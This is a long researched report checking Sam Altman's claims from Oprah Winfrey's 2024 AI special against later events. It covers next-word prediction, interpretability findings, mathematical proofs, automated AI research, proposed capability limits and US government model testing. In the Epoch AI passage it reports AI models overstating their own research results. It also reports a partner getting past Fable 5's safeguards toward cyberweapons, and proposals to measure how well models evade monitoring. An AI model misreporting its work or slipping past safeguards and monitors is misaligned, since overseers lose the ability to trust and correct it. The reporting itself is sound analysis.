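# Sam Altman's claims on Oprah Winfrey's 2024 special "AI and the Future of Us", and how they have held up

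## The broadcast and its reception

*AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special* is an hour-long television programme about artificial intelligence that the American network ABC broadcast on 12 September 2024. Oprah Winfrey, who hosted a popular talk show for 25 years, interviewed seven people for it. The first was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman told her how systems like ChatGPT learn, what progress he would consider too fast, what he wanted the government to do about safety, what worried him and what he hoped life would be like in ten years. Much of what he said can be compared with events up to December 2026. Most of it did not forecast anything by a specific date, though, and judging his hopes and worries as if they did would be unfair to him in some cases and too kind in others.

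### The programme

ABC's parent company, Disney Entertainment Television, announced the special two weeks ahead in *Oprah Winfrey To Host New Primetime Special* (2024). The release on ABC's own site, *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'*, lists it for 8:00 to 9:03 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday 12 September, with streaming on Hulu from the next day. Cape Argus' *AI risks and realities* (2024) wrongly gives the date as 10 September, and MediaPost's *Key Takeaways From Oprah Winfrey's AI Special* wrongly gives it as 17 September. A reviewer for the entertainment site Laughing Place wrote on the night of the broadcast that the special had just aired and would reach Hulu on 13 September, which fits only ABC's date.

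Winfrey's company, Harpo Productions, made the programme, and she was an executive producer alongside Josh Tyrangiel of Backstory Partners. It runs for 45 minutes without advertisements, according to Disney+'s *AI and the Future of Us* (2024). Laughing Place put each guest's time at about five minutes.

ABC said Altman would explain AI in layman's terms and discuss the responsibility borne by the people who run AI companies. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, spoke about the promise of AI in science, health and education, and its effect on jobs. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, gave the demonstrations. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, warned about the risks of very powerful AI. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, talked about criminals and hostile governments. The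 last guest, the novelist Marilynne Robinson, spoke about what AI might do to human values.

### OpenAI and its models in September 2024

Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to Disney Entertainment Television's *Sam Altman* (2024), a short biography released with the special. ChatGPT was less than two years old when the programme aired. The Edge Malaysia (2024) reported at the end of August that it had more than 200 million weekly users, twice as many as in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Within five days he had an agreement to return, with a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported.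 Winfrey raised the episode when she asked why the public should trust him.

Earlier on the day of the broadcast, OpenAI released a model called o1-preview. It was a language model, meaning an AI system that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, but OpenAI had also trained it to work through a problem at some length before answering. OpenAI (2024) gave an example of what this could do. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad the older GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems, and the new kind of model solved 83%. (The second figure seems to belong to a version still in development, not to o1-preview itself.)

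At its release, o1-preview was close to the best model available. The research group Epoch AI ranks models by general capability, and its page *o1-preview* places the model second of 71 at its release and joint 151st of 247 today. The same page lists a measure from the evaluation group METR: the longest task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at least half the time. o1-preview's result was about 20 minutes, and the best is now more than 17 hours. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, o1-preview scored 10%, and the top score is now 93%. Winfrey had recorded her conversation with Altman some time before, and the ChatGPT that most people had tried by then ran not on o1-preview but on GPT-4o, which managed nine minutes on METR's measure.

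### What Altman said, and how far the record can be trusted

No full transcript of the special seems to be public, so this report relies on journalists' quotations and paraphrases of Altman. These mostly agree where they overlap. For instance, Quartz and Cape Argus print the same sentence about safety testing, and MediaPost has it almost word for word.

MediaPost needs more care than the other sources because its quotations come from a preview that ABC supplied before the broadcast, and it edited and paraphrased Winfrey's questions. The answer on testing and Altman's remark that he talks to somebody in government every few days certainly aired, since Quartz reported them afterwards. But MediaPost also quotes him describing an AI system that could do AI research better than all of OpenAI. That answer is missing from the accounts published after the broadcast by Quartz, TechBriefly (2024) and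 Notebookcheck, in *Oprah Winfrey interviews AI technology leaders and public in ABC broadcast*. It is also missing from the fullest report of his hopes and fears, *ChatGPT's Sam Altman Says This Is the One Thing Keeps Him Up*, by the Entrepreneur reporter Sherin Shibu. Viewers may therefore never have heard it, although Altman did say it to Winfrey.

*Oprah Meets AI*, a review in Book and Film Globe by the technology writer Omar Gallaga, is the source for one more of Altman's beliefs. The table below sorts the claims by kind. A conditional claim is a statement about what would follow if something happened, not a prediction that it will.

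| What Altman said | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A system that learns to predict the next word also learns the concepts underneath | Description | Cape Argus |
| An AI better at AI research than all of OpenAI, with a button for "improve really fast", would be moving too fast | Conditional claim | MediaPost |
| Government should work out how to test AI systems for safety, as it does aircraft and medicines | Policy proposal | Quartz |
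| If we get good at testing now, settling the regulations later will be easier | Conditional claim | MediaPost |
| OpenAI can earn trust by releasing AI, being open about its abilities and holding back what fails its own safety criteria | Description | Notebookcheck |
| The AI industry is dealing with its lack of diversity, but too slowly | Description | Notebookcheck |
| OpenAI cannot control how fast people take up AI | Description | Shibu |
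| AI could change the world and the economy very quickly, and has not done so yet | Worry | Shibu |
| AI's usefulness will outweigh its drawbacks | Hope | Book and Film Globe |
| In ten years only imagination will limit people, who will have AI and abundant energy to work with | Hope | Shibu |

The belief that usefulness will win out is the closest to a plain forecast, but it has no date. It is also Gallaga's paraphrase, so Altman may have put it more cautiously.

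When Winfrey pointed out that the people creating AI are mostly white men, Altman agreed that change was slower than ideal, in Notebookcheck's paraphrase, and said he hoped everyone would be able to use AI to make new things. Notebookcheck's account includes no figure or target that his answer could be checked against.

### What the critics expected and what ABC showed

Critics objected to the special before they had seen any of it. Slashdot's *Oprah's Upcoming AI Television Special Sparks Outrage Among Tech Critics* reproduces an Ars Technica report on the first reactions. Brian Merchant, an author who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, called the programme an "extended sales pitch" for a business that he said was flagging and whose bubble was about to burst. Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing several AI companies, said the supposed experts were not experts. She expected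 a "misinformed marketing event" whose stars had money at stake and would ignore the harm AI was already doing.

The technologist and blogger Anil Dash made the most detailed prediction two days after the announcement, in *How Oprah will screw up the AI story* (2024). Dash expected the special to show only recent commercial products, mostly ones in which Altman and Gates had a financial interest, and to present state-led work on AI only as an arms race with China. The dangers discussed would be lost creative jobs or contrived scenarios about the future. He predicted that nobody would speak for labour, or mention consent to the use of people's data in training or the use of AI to choose targets in war. He expected Winfrey to end with feel-good sentiment.

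On 4 September, before the broadcast, the blogger John Gruber answered the special's critics, in particular Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who had said that Brownlee should be ashamed of taking part. Gruber objected that they were judging the programme by its guest list, and that the list included obvious sceptics. His objection was reasonable, but a guest list is some guide to the content of such a short programme, and the critics' judgements from it proved fairly accurate.

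Altman had an obvious stake in how AI was portrayed, and Microsoft, the company Gates co-founded, had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Brownlee's video demonstration, according to TechBriefly, used Sora, OpenAI's own video generator. The seven guests included no academic AI researcher and no one from a trade union. The published accounts do not mention copyright, consent or autonomous weapons. A short review might omit these topics, but Notebookcheck went through the special guest by guest and would probably have mentioned a segment on any of them. The special did cover the arms race, at least in part. Altman told Winfrey that he talks with officials about what the United States must do to lead, and Wray's greatest worry was a Chinese hacking programme whose staff, he said, outnumber the FBI's by fifty to one.

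The critics were mostly wrong about how the programme would treat danger. A mother described a call in what sounded like her daughter's frightened voice, which a thief had cloned with AI to extort money. Wray talked about criminals who use AI to make sexual images of teenagers and then blackmail them. Ortiz had expected the programme to leave out harms like these, which people had already suffered, though the harm to artists that concerned her most does not seem to have come up. Harris called for laws to slow AI development down. Robinson compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, in which a few people built the atomic bomb without public discussion, and said that humanity does not love its own existence enough. Winfrey closed by telling viewers that the stakes "could not be higher".

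Merchant's remark about flagging fortunes was doubtful at the time and has held up badly since. Shibu cites a Bloomberg report from 12 September that OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, up from $86 billion. A bubble would also produce a high valuation, so the figure is stronger evidence against the first half of Merchant's complaint than against the second.

### The reviews

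Gallaga, who had seen predictions of a puff piece, liked the special. He thought Winfrey laid out a serious set of fears, asked hard questions, particularly of Altman, and made a sprawling subject clear to people who do not follow technology. He described Brownlee's second demonstration, in which a laptop read out a tongue-twister in a copy of Brownlee's voice within seconds, and Winfrey swore, which ABC had to bleep. Gallaga agreed with the critics that an hour of prime-time television gives the industry a kind of approval, whatever anybody says in it.

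Laughing Place's reviewer called the special the scariest movie of the year, partly as a complaint. The reviewer wrote that Altman and Gates gave "vague non-answers" when Winfrey raised people's fears, and that Harris and Raskin were plainly frightened but had no apparent way to get the regulation they wanted. The reviewer reserved their praise for Robinson. Notebookcheck found Altman's answer about what keeps him up at night confusing, and TechBriefly found him vague about trust.

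These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Gallaga was mainly judging Winfrey's questions and the others were judging Altman's answers. The interview's five-minute length left little time to press him and may explain some of the vagueness, but it also meant that several of the claims in the table reached the public without a follow-up question.

### Winfrey's own view, then and since

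Winfrey told ABC's Rebecca Jarvis on the day of the broadcast that she had never used AI before she first talked to Altman (Najib and Dunn, 2024, *Oprah Winfrey discusses her experience using AI*). Her first request was for Airbnb listings for a friend, and the speed of the answer struck her as miraculous. She said people should be disciplined about AI rather than scared of it, and should act early enough to avoid the position they are now in with social media.

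In a Washington Post interview that Quartz summarised, Winfrey looked forward to a personal tutor for every child and to doctors with more time for their patients, but she did not expect lawmakers to regulate AI "until it's too late". She compared AI to cars, which got seat belts and speed limits only after they had done a great deal of damage. She also thought that people would have to develop a "suspicion muscle" against scams and fakes, and added that this is no way to live. She was much less hopeful about government than Altman, her first guest, who told her that officials were already starting to work out how to test AI systems.

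In 2026 Winfrey discussed AI again on her podcast, at greater length and in a darker tone. Cockatoo's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, the transcript of a March episode, opens with the question of how AI could physically eliminate the human race. The speaker who answers describes a cyberattack that cuts off power, water, hospitals and transport in every country at once, but concedes that even this would not kill everyone. Harris and Raskin also returned that spring, this time with a studio audience. Their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, shared the recording in April as *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey* (2026). It described the 2024 special as an introduction and wrote that the new conversation "goes much deeper".

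In May, Winfrey's guests came from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. She had not used AI before she met Altman, but the Cockatoo transcript of the May episode shows that by then she was using it for research all the time. She said she had kept it away from her interview questions because she wanted those to come from her own heart, but that morning she had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what to ask the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Claude's question began with Amodei's own statement that the technology he is building might cause human extinction.

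## What AI models learn and how fast they improve

### How a language model learns

To explain how ChatGPT learns, Altman told Winfrey that OpenAI shows the system a thousand words in a row and asks it to predict what comes next. "The system learns to predict, and then in there, it learns the underlying concepts," Cape Argus quoted him as saying. The part about prediction is uncontroversial. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described the training in the same way in a talk that Stanford eCorner (2023) published.

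Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She dropped an ice cube into the hot tea and it melted". The model receives everything before "melted" and gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary: perhaps 50% to "melted", 20% to "floated", 10% to "cracked" and almost nothing to "sang". The next word is "melted", so the training program changes the model's internal numbers slightly to make "melted" more likely after words like these. It repeats this for trillions of words. Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same. The error for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word, so 50% gives an error of 0.69 and 90% would give 0.11. Researchers call the average of these errors the model's loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

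A model is too small to memorise all its training text. It has to predict what happens to ice in tea, butter in a pan and snow in April, and an internal representation of melting would help with all three. This is the argument for Altman's second clause. Cape Argus objected that many experts regard such models as statistical machines that find patterns in data without grasping what the data mean. Some critics call them "stochastic parrots". A text contains only words and their relations to other words, so a model could learn that "melted" tends to follow "ice" and "hot" without having anything that corresponds to ice or heat. Its answers would usually look the same either way, so to find out which account is right, researchers have to look inside the model or set it problems that no familiar pattern would solve.

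### Looking inside the models

In a conversation with Bill Gates released in January 2024, Altman had been more modest about how much anyone understood of what happens inside AI models. He spoke of "the little bits we do understand" and of how vast the models are, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*. Gates was "pretty sure" that people would understand them within five years.

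Anthropic has since produced some of the best evidence on whether models learn concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It found patterns of internal activity that represented Texas and naming a capital, which together led to the answer, Austin. A model that had merely stored "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" as a combination would not need the step through Texas. To check that the model used this step, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

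Another result from the same work partly supports the sceptics. The model added 36 and 59 by doing two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned a real method of addition, but its explanation seems to have come from the way people write about addition. Lindsey and colleagues also got a satisfying account from their tracing technique for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

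Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a single neuron, one of the small computing units that make up a model, rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The standard view had been that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make it somewhat imprecise to speak of concepts in a model at all. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had argued much the same as Anthropic a month earlier in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job. However, people name these concepts after seeing what activates a neuron, so a name may cover something looser than the human idea.

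A complete explanation still looks distant. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting its effort from that goal, which had proven difficult, to safety work with quicker results. Gates's five years run until around the end of 2028.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Eleven days after the broadcast, Altman told Ina Fried of Axios (2024) that people get very hung up on the fact that a model only learns to predict the next fragment of text. He proposed a different test, asking whether anyone would still want to have that debate once AI "can start to prove unproven mathematical theorems".

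AI models can now do more than repeat what people have written. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built many other results. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of values. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the program Lean had checked OpenAI's proof step by step. Anthropic posted its own refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found with no human input. Neither system had such a proof to copy. Much of the existing literature assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated what people usually write would have assumed the same.

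The proofs support what Altman told Winfrey less directly than they seem to. He said that models learn the concepts through prediction, but models that write proofs have also had a great deal of other training. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. The concepts behind a proof may come partly from this second stage. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because text can completely define a mathematical object but not the warmth of tea. A critic who thinks that meaning requires contact with the world beyond text could accept all of these proofs and still object.

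Altman told Winfrey that models learn concepts, which is a narrower claim than the one such critics attack. The swap of Texas for California shows a model using a concept. Whether this counts as understanding depends on what "understanding" means. It might mean applying a concept correctly in new cases, being able to explain how one applied it, or having some experience of the thing itself. The sum of 36 and 59 shows that a model can apply a concept correctly without being able to explain how it did so. Neither neurons nor proofs reveal much about whether a model has experience of the thing itself.

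### From o1 to the models of 2026

Altman also described "a pretty steep rate of improvement" since 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 83% that OpenAI reported on the Mathematical Olympiad's qualifying exam is a convenient baseline for checking later progress. The exam has 15 questions with whole-number answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 reached 83% by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. With one attempt, o1 averaged 74%, and o1-preview, the version available to the public, averaged 45%. Altman therefore overstated what the public had when he told Fried that anyone on the internet could now use a tool better at mathematics than all but the top few hundred American students.

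In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad itself, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The Olympiad is much harder than the qualifying exam and requires full proofs instead of numerical answers. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

AI has improved as much at research calculations. In September 2024 Altman repeated to Fried the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI had gone from a very incompetent graduate student to a mediocre one. Two years later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, for less than $3 each on average, and found errors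 in some of the human solutions.

Altman's descriptions did not always match what the models could do. He told Fried that one could see "the glimmers" of AI advancing scientific discovery in o1. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 was "the first moment where you see a glimmer of AI doing new science", in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. If that was right, his claim about o1 was premature. He also told Cowen there was a chance GPT-6 would "really do it", which the physics results support.

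The best result on METR's measure of task length, a rough guide to the rate of improvement, has grown about fiftyfold since the broadcast, or about sixfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's 2026 update, puts the growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold more recently, and it predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. So the improvement that Altman called steep has sped up. The task lengths are much shorter, however, if a model has to succeed more than half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figure was about 12 hours at 50% success and only 70 minutes at 80%.

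Much of the gain came from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that this stage produced the advances of o1, o3 and GPT-5, while the growth of pretraining had nearly stalled, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest the stall was temporary. Its pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 to 0.876 at GPT-4.5 and has since reached about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

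### Would AI that improves itself be "too fast"?

Winfrey asked Altman whether AI was growing and evolving too quickly. In the preview that MediaPost quoted, he replied that one example of moving too fast would be an AI system "better at doing AI research than all of OpenAI" that somebody could tell to improve at the push of a button. No such system existed in 2024, so he did not address whether the pace was already too fast. His example combines two conditions that could occur separately. A system might outdo all of OpenAI's researchers but still need people to approve each experiment, and a much weaker one might improve itself without supervision, but only slowly.

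OpenAI has since set public targets for the research ability. Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) reports that Altman hosted a livestream in October 2025 on plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI met the first target on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company now targets March 2028 for the automated researcher.

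By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with some independence, were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* treats it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, without implying that they could replace three researchers. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

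*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested a harder part of the job. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention. Unreleased models such as those behind the 3-SAT proofs may well do better. Still, an intern that completes well-defined tasks and a model that recovers 15% of one human advance are both far from a system that outperforms a whole company of researchers.

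How much these systems speed up research is harder to establish, even from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually broad access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The same criticism applies to Altman's example, because AI could make progress dangerously fast while remaining worse at research than all of OpenAI.

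OpenAI does not have the button Altman described. People there still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to train larger systems, pause or release. Even with a button, improving AI would require experiments, which need computing power. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. But the company is working towards part of what Altman described. It wants an automated researcher to improve AI repeatedly under human supervision, and hopes that such a system will also work on safety. It says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to models that reliably do what people intend while building their own successors.

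OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slower pace before either condition was met. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also argued that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against AI. Kahn fairly called this circular, since the defence depends on more of the progress that creates the danger. Pachocki's warning also shows that Altman's 2024 example is a weak guide to the right speed, because oversight can fall behind long before a model outperforms a whole lab.

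### Limits on how capable AI becomes

As a remedy, Pachocki proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. Labs would agree not to pass a given level until their ability to understand and monitor their models reached a particular milestone.

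On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

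*People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The essay did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh on the principle, which would restrict OpenAI if enforced, but accurate about the proposal so far, because it gives no number that a lab could exceed.

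Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the offer to share data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives some of his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with the scores from Anthropic's index of general capability.

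| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, so a limit based on loss would have applied equally to both, even though o1 was much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks third in capability. These are older models, and falling loss has since accompanied large gains, so loss is still a useful measure, but a limit based on it would fail to cover some of the changes it should cover.

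Kaplan's second objection is that labs could change the number by arranging the training or formatting the test differently. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' curves fall but not their levels. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to his article as quoted in The Rupture Brief. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in the choice of measure, but figures OpenAI reported in September make the third objection more credible. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons in August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and extra work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity.

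Kaplan wants labs to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. The measure of research speed is more closely related than perplexity to the danger Altman described to Winfrey in 2024, but METR found it very hard to measure precisely at Anthropic.

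## Government safety testing and holding back risky models

Altman told Winfrey in 2024 that one of the first things to do was to get the government to start working out how to test AI systems for safety, "like we do for aircraft or new medicines". He added that "this is now happening". According to MediaPost, he also said that if "we can get good at that now", it will be easier to work out the regulatory framework later.

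Altman's comparison to aircraft and medicines suggested much stricter oversight than he literally proposed. A regulator must approve a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly passengers in it, and a new medicine before a company can sell it. Altman did not say that companies should have to submit their models for testing, or that a bad result should stop a release.

### What was already happening

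The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, two weeks before the broadcast. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release. It would work with the companies to study how to evaluate and reduce the risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

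Altman was right that government testing had begun. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They also left out the other leading developers and did not require the test results to be made public (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The institute could advise OpenAI, but NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a model.

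### Was Altman being inconsistent?

Quartz contrasted Altman's call for testing with OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on the existential dangers of AI. OpenAI said its other research efforts would absorb the work. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a company can reorganise its safety research, even badly, and still sincerely want the government to test its models.

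OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 bill is better evidence. The bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* explains that developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before deployment and be able to shut them down. That is fairly close to what Altman described to Winfrey, and OpenAI had come out against the bill only three weeks earlier.

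OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concerned national security and federal agencies had the expertise. It said that state agencies would compete for the few people who understood the subject, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, since the letter didn't object to the testing itself, but it did object to state officials enforcing the bill's safety protocols.

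OpenAI's position was consistent in principle, since the same letter endorsed a bill in Congress that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. In practice, OpenAI was opposing a state duty that was close to passing in favour of a federal one that did not exist. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September 2024, and Congress has still not passed a federal equivalent.

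### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Altman had asked for far more in May 2023, when he first testified to the Senate. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules*, he proposed a new agency that would license large AI models, along with safety regulations and tests that models must pass before release. The agency could also take a licence away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, discussed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The law firm Pillsbury summarised the idea as requiring a developer to make a case that its system was safe and prove that its benefits outweighed its harms.

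Two years later Altman sounded very different. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, summarised him as saying that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. In the transcript below that summary, Altman's claim was narrower. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process run by the government, and Altman said that would be disastrous. Cruz's question was leading, and someone could oppose such a process but still support compulsory testing.

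But Altman did not suggest a lighter form of approval. He complained about the EU's long process before a company can release a model, and said he was nervous about setting standards too early. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, he replied: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, all from technology companies, said yes. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called his testimony a striking reversal, since licensing had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023. That description is fair on the issue of government approval.

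Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, though he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He returned to his aircraft comparison, saying that people who board a plane do not think about doing the safety testing themselves and simply want to trust it. But passengers can trust a plane partly because a regulator can refuse to certify it, and Altman had rejected prior approval for AI minutes earlier.

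What he told Winfrey is compatible with either of these positions. A supporter of licensing would want the government to become good at testing first, and so might an opponent who hoped voluntary tests would make licensing unnecessary.

### The 2026 executive order

President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fits what the Congressional Research Service describes as an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

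The present testing system comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

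All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. OpenAI agreed within days to take part, as *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported on 5 June.

### How voluntary is the testing?

The government soon restricted access to two Anthropic models without relying on the order. Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking abilities, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. The Miami Herald, citing a person close to Anthropic, reported that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the newer Mythos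 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the method had revealed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI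 models* (2026).

On 24 June, less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, Altman told his staff that the government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came from the offices in charge of cybersecurity and science policy, which were concerned about hacking.

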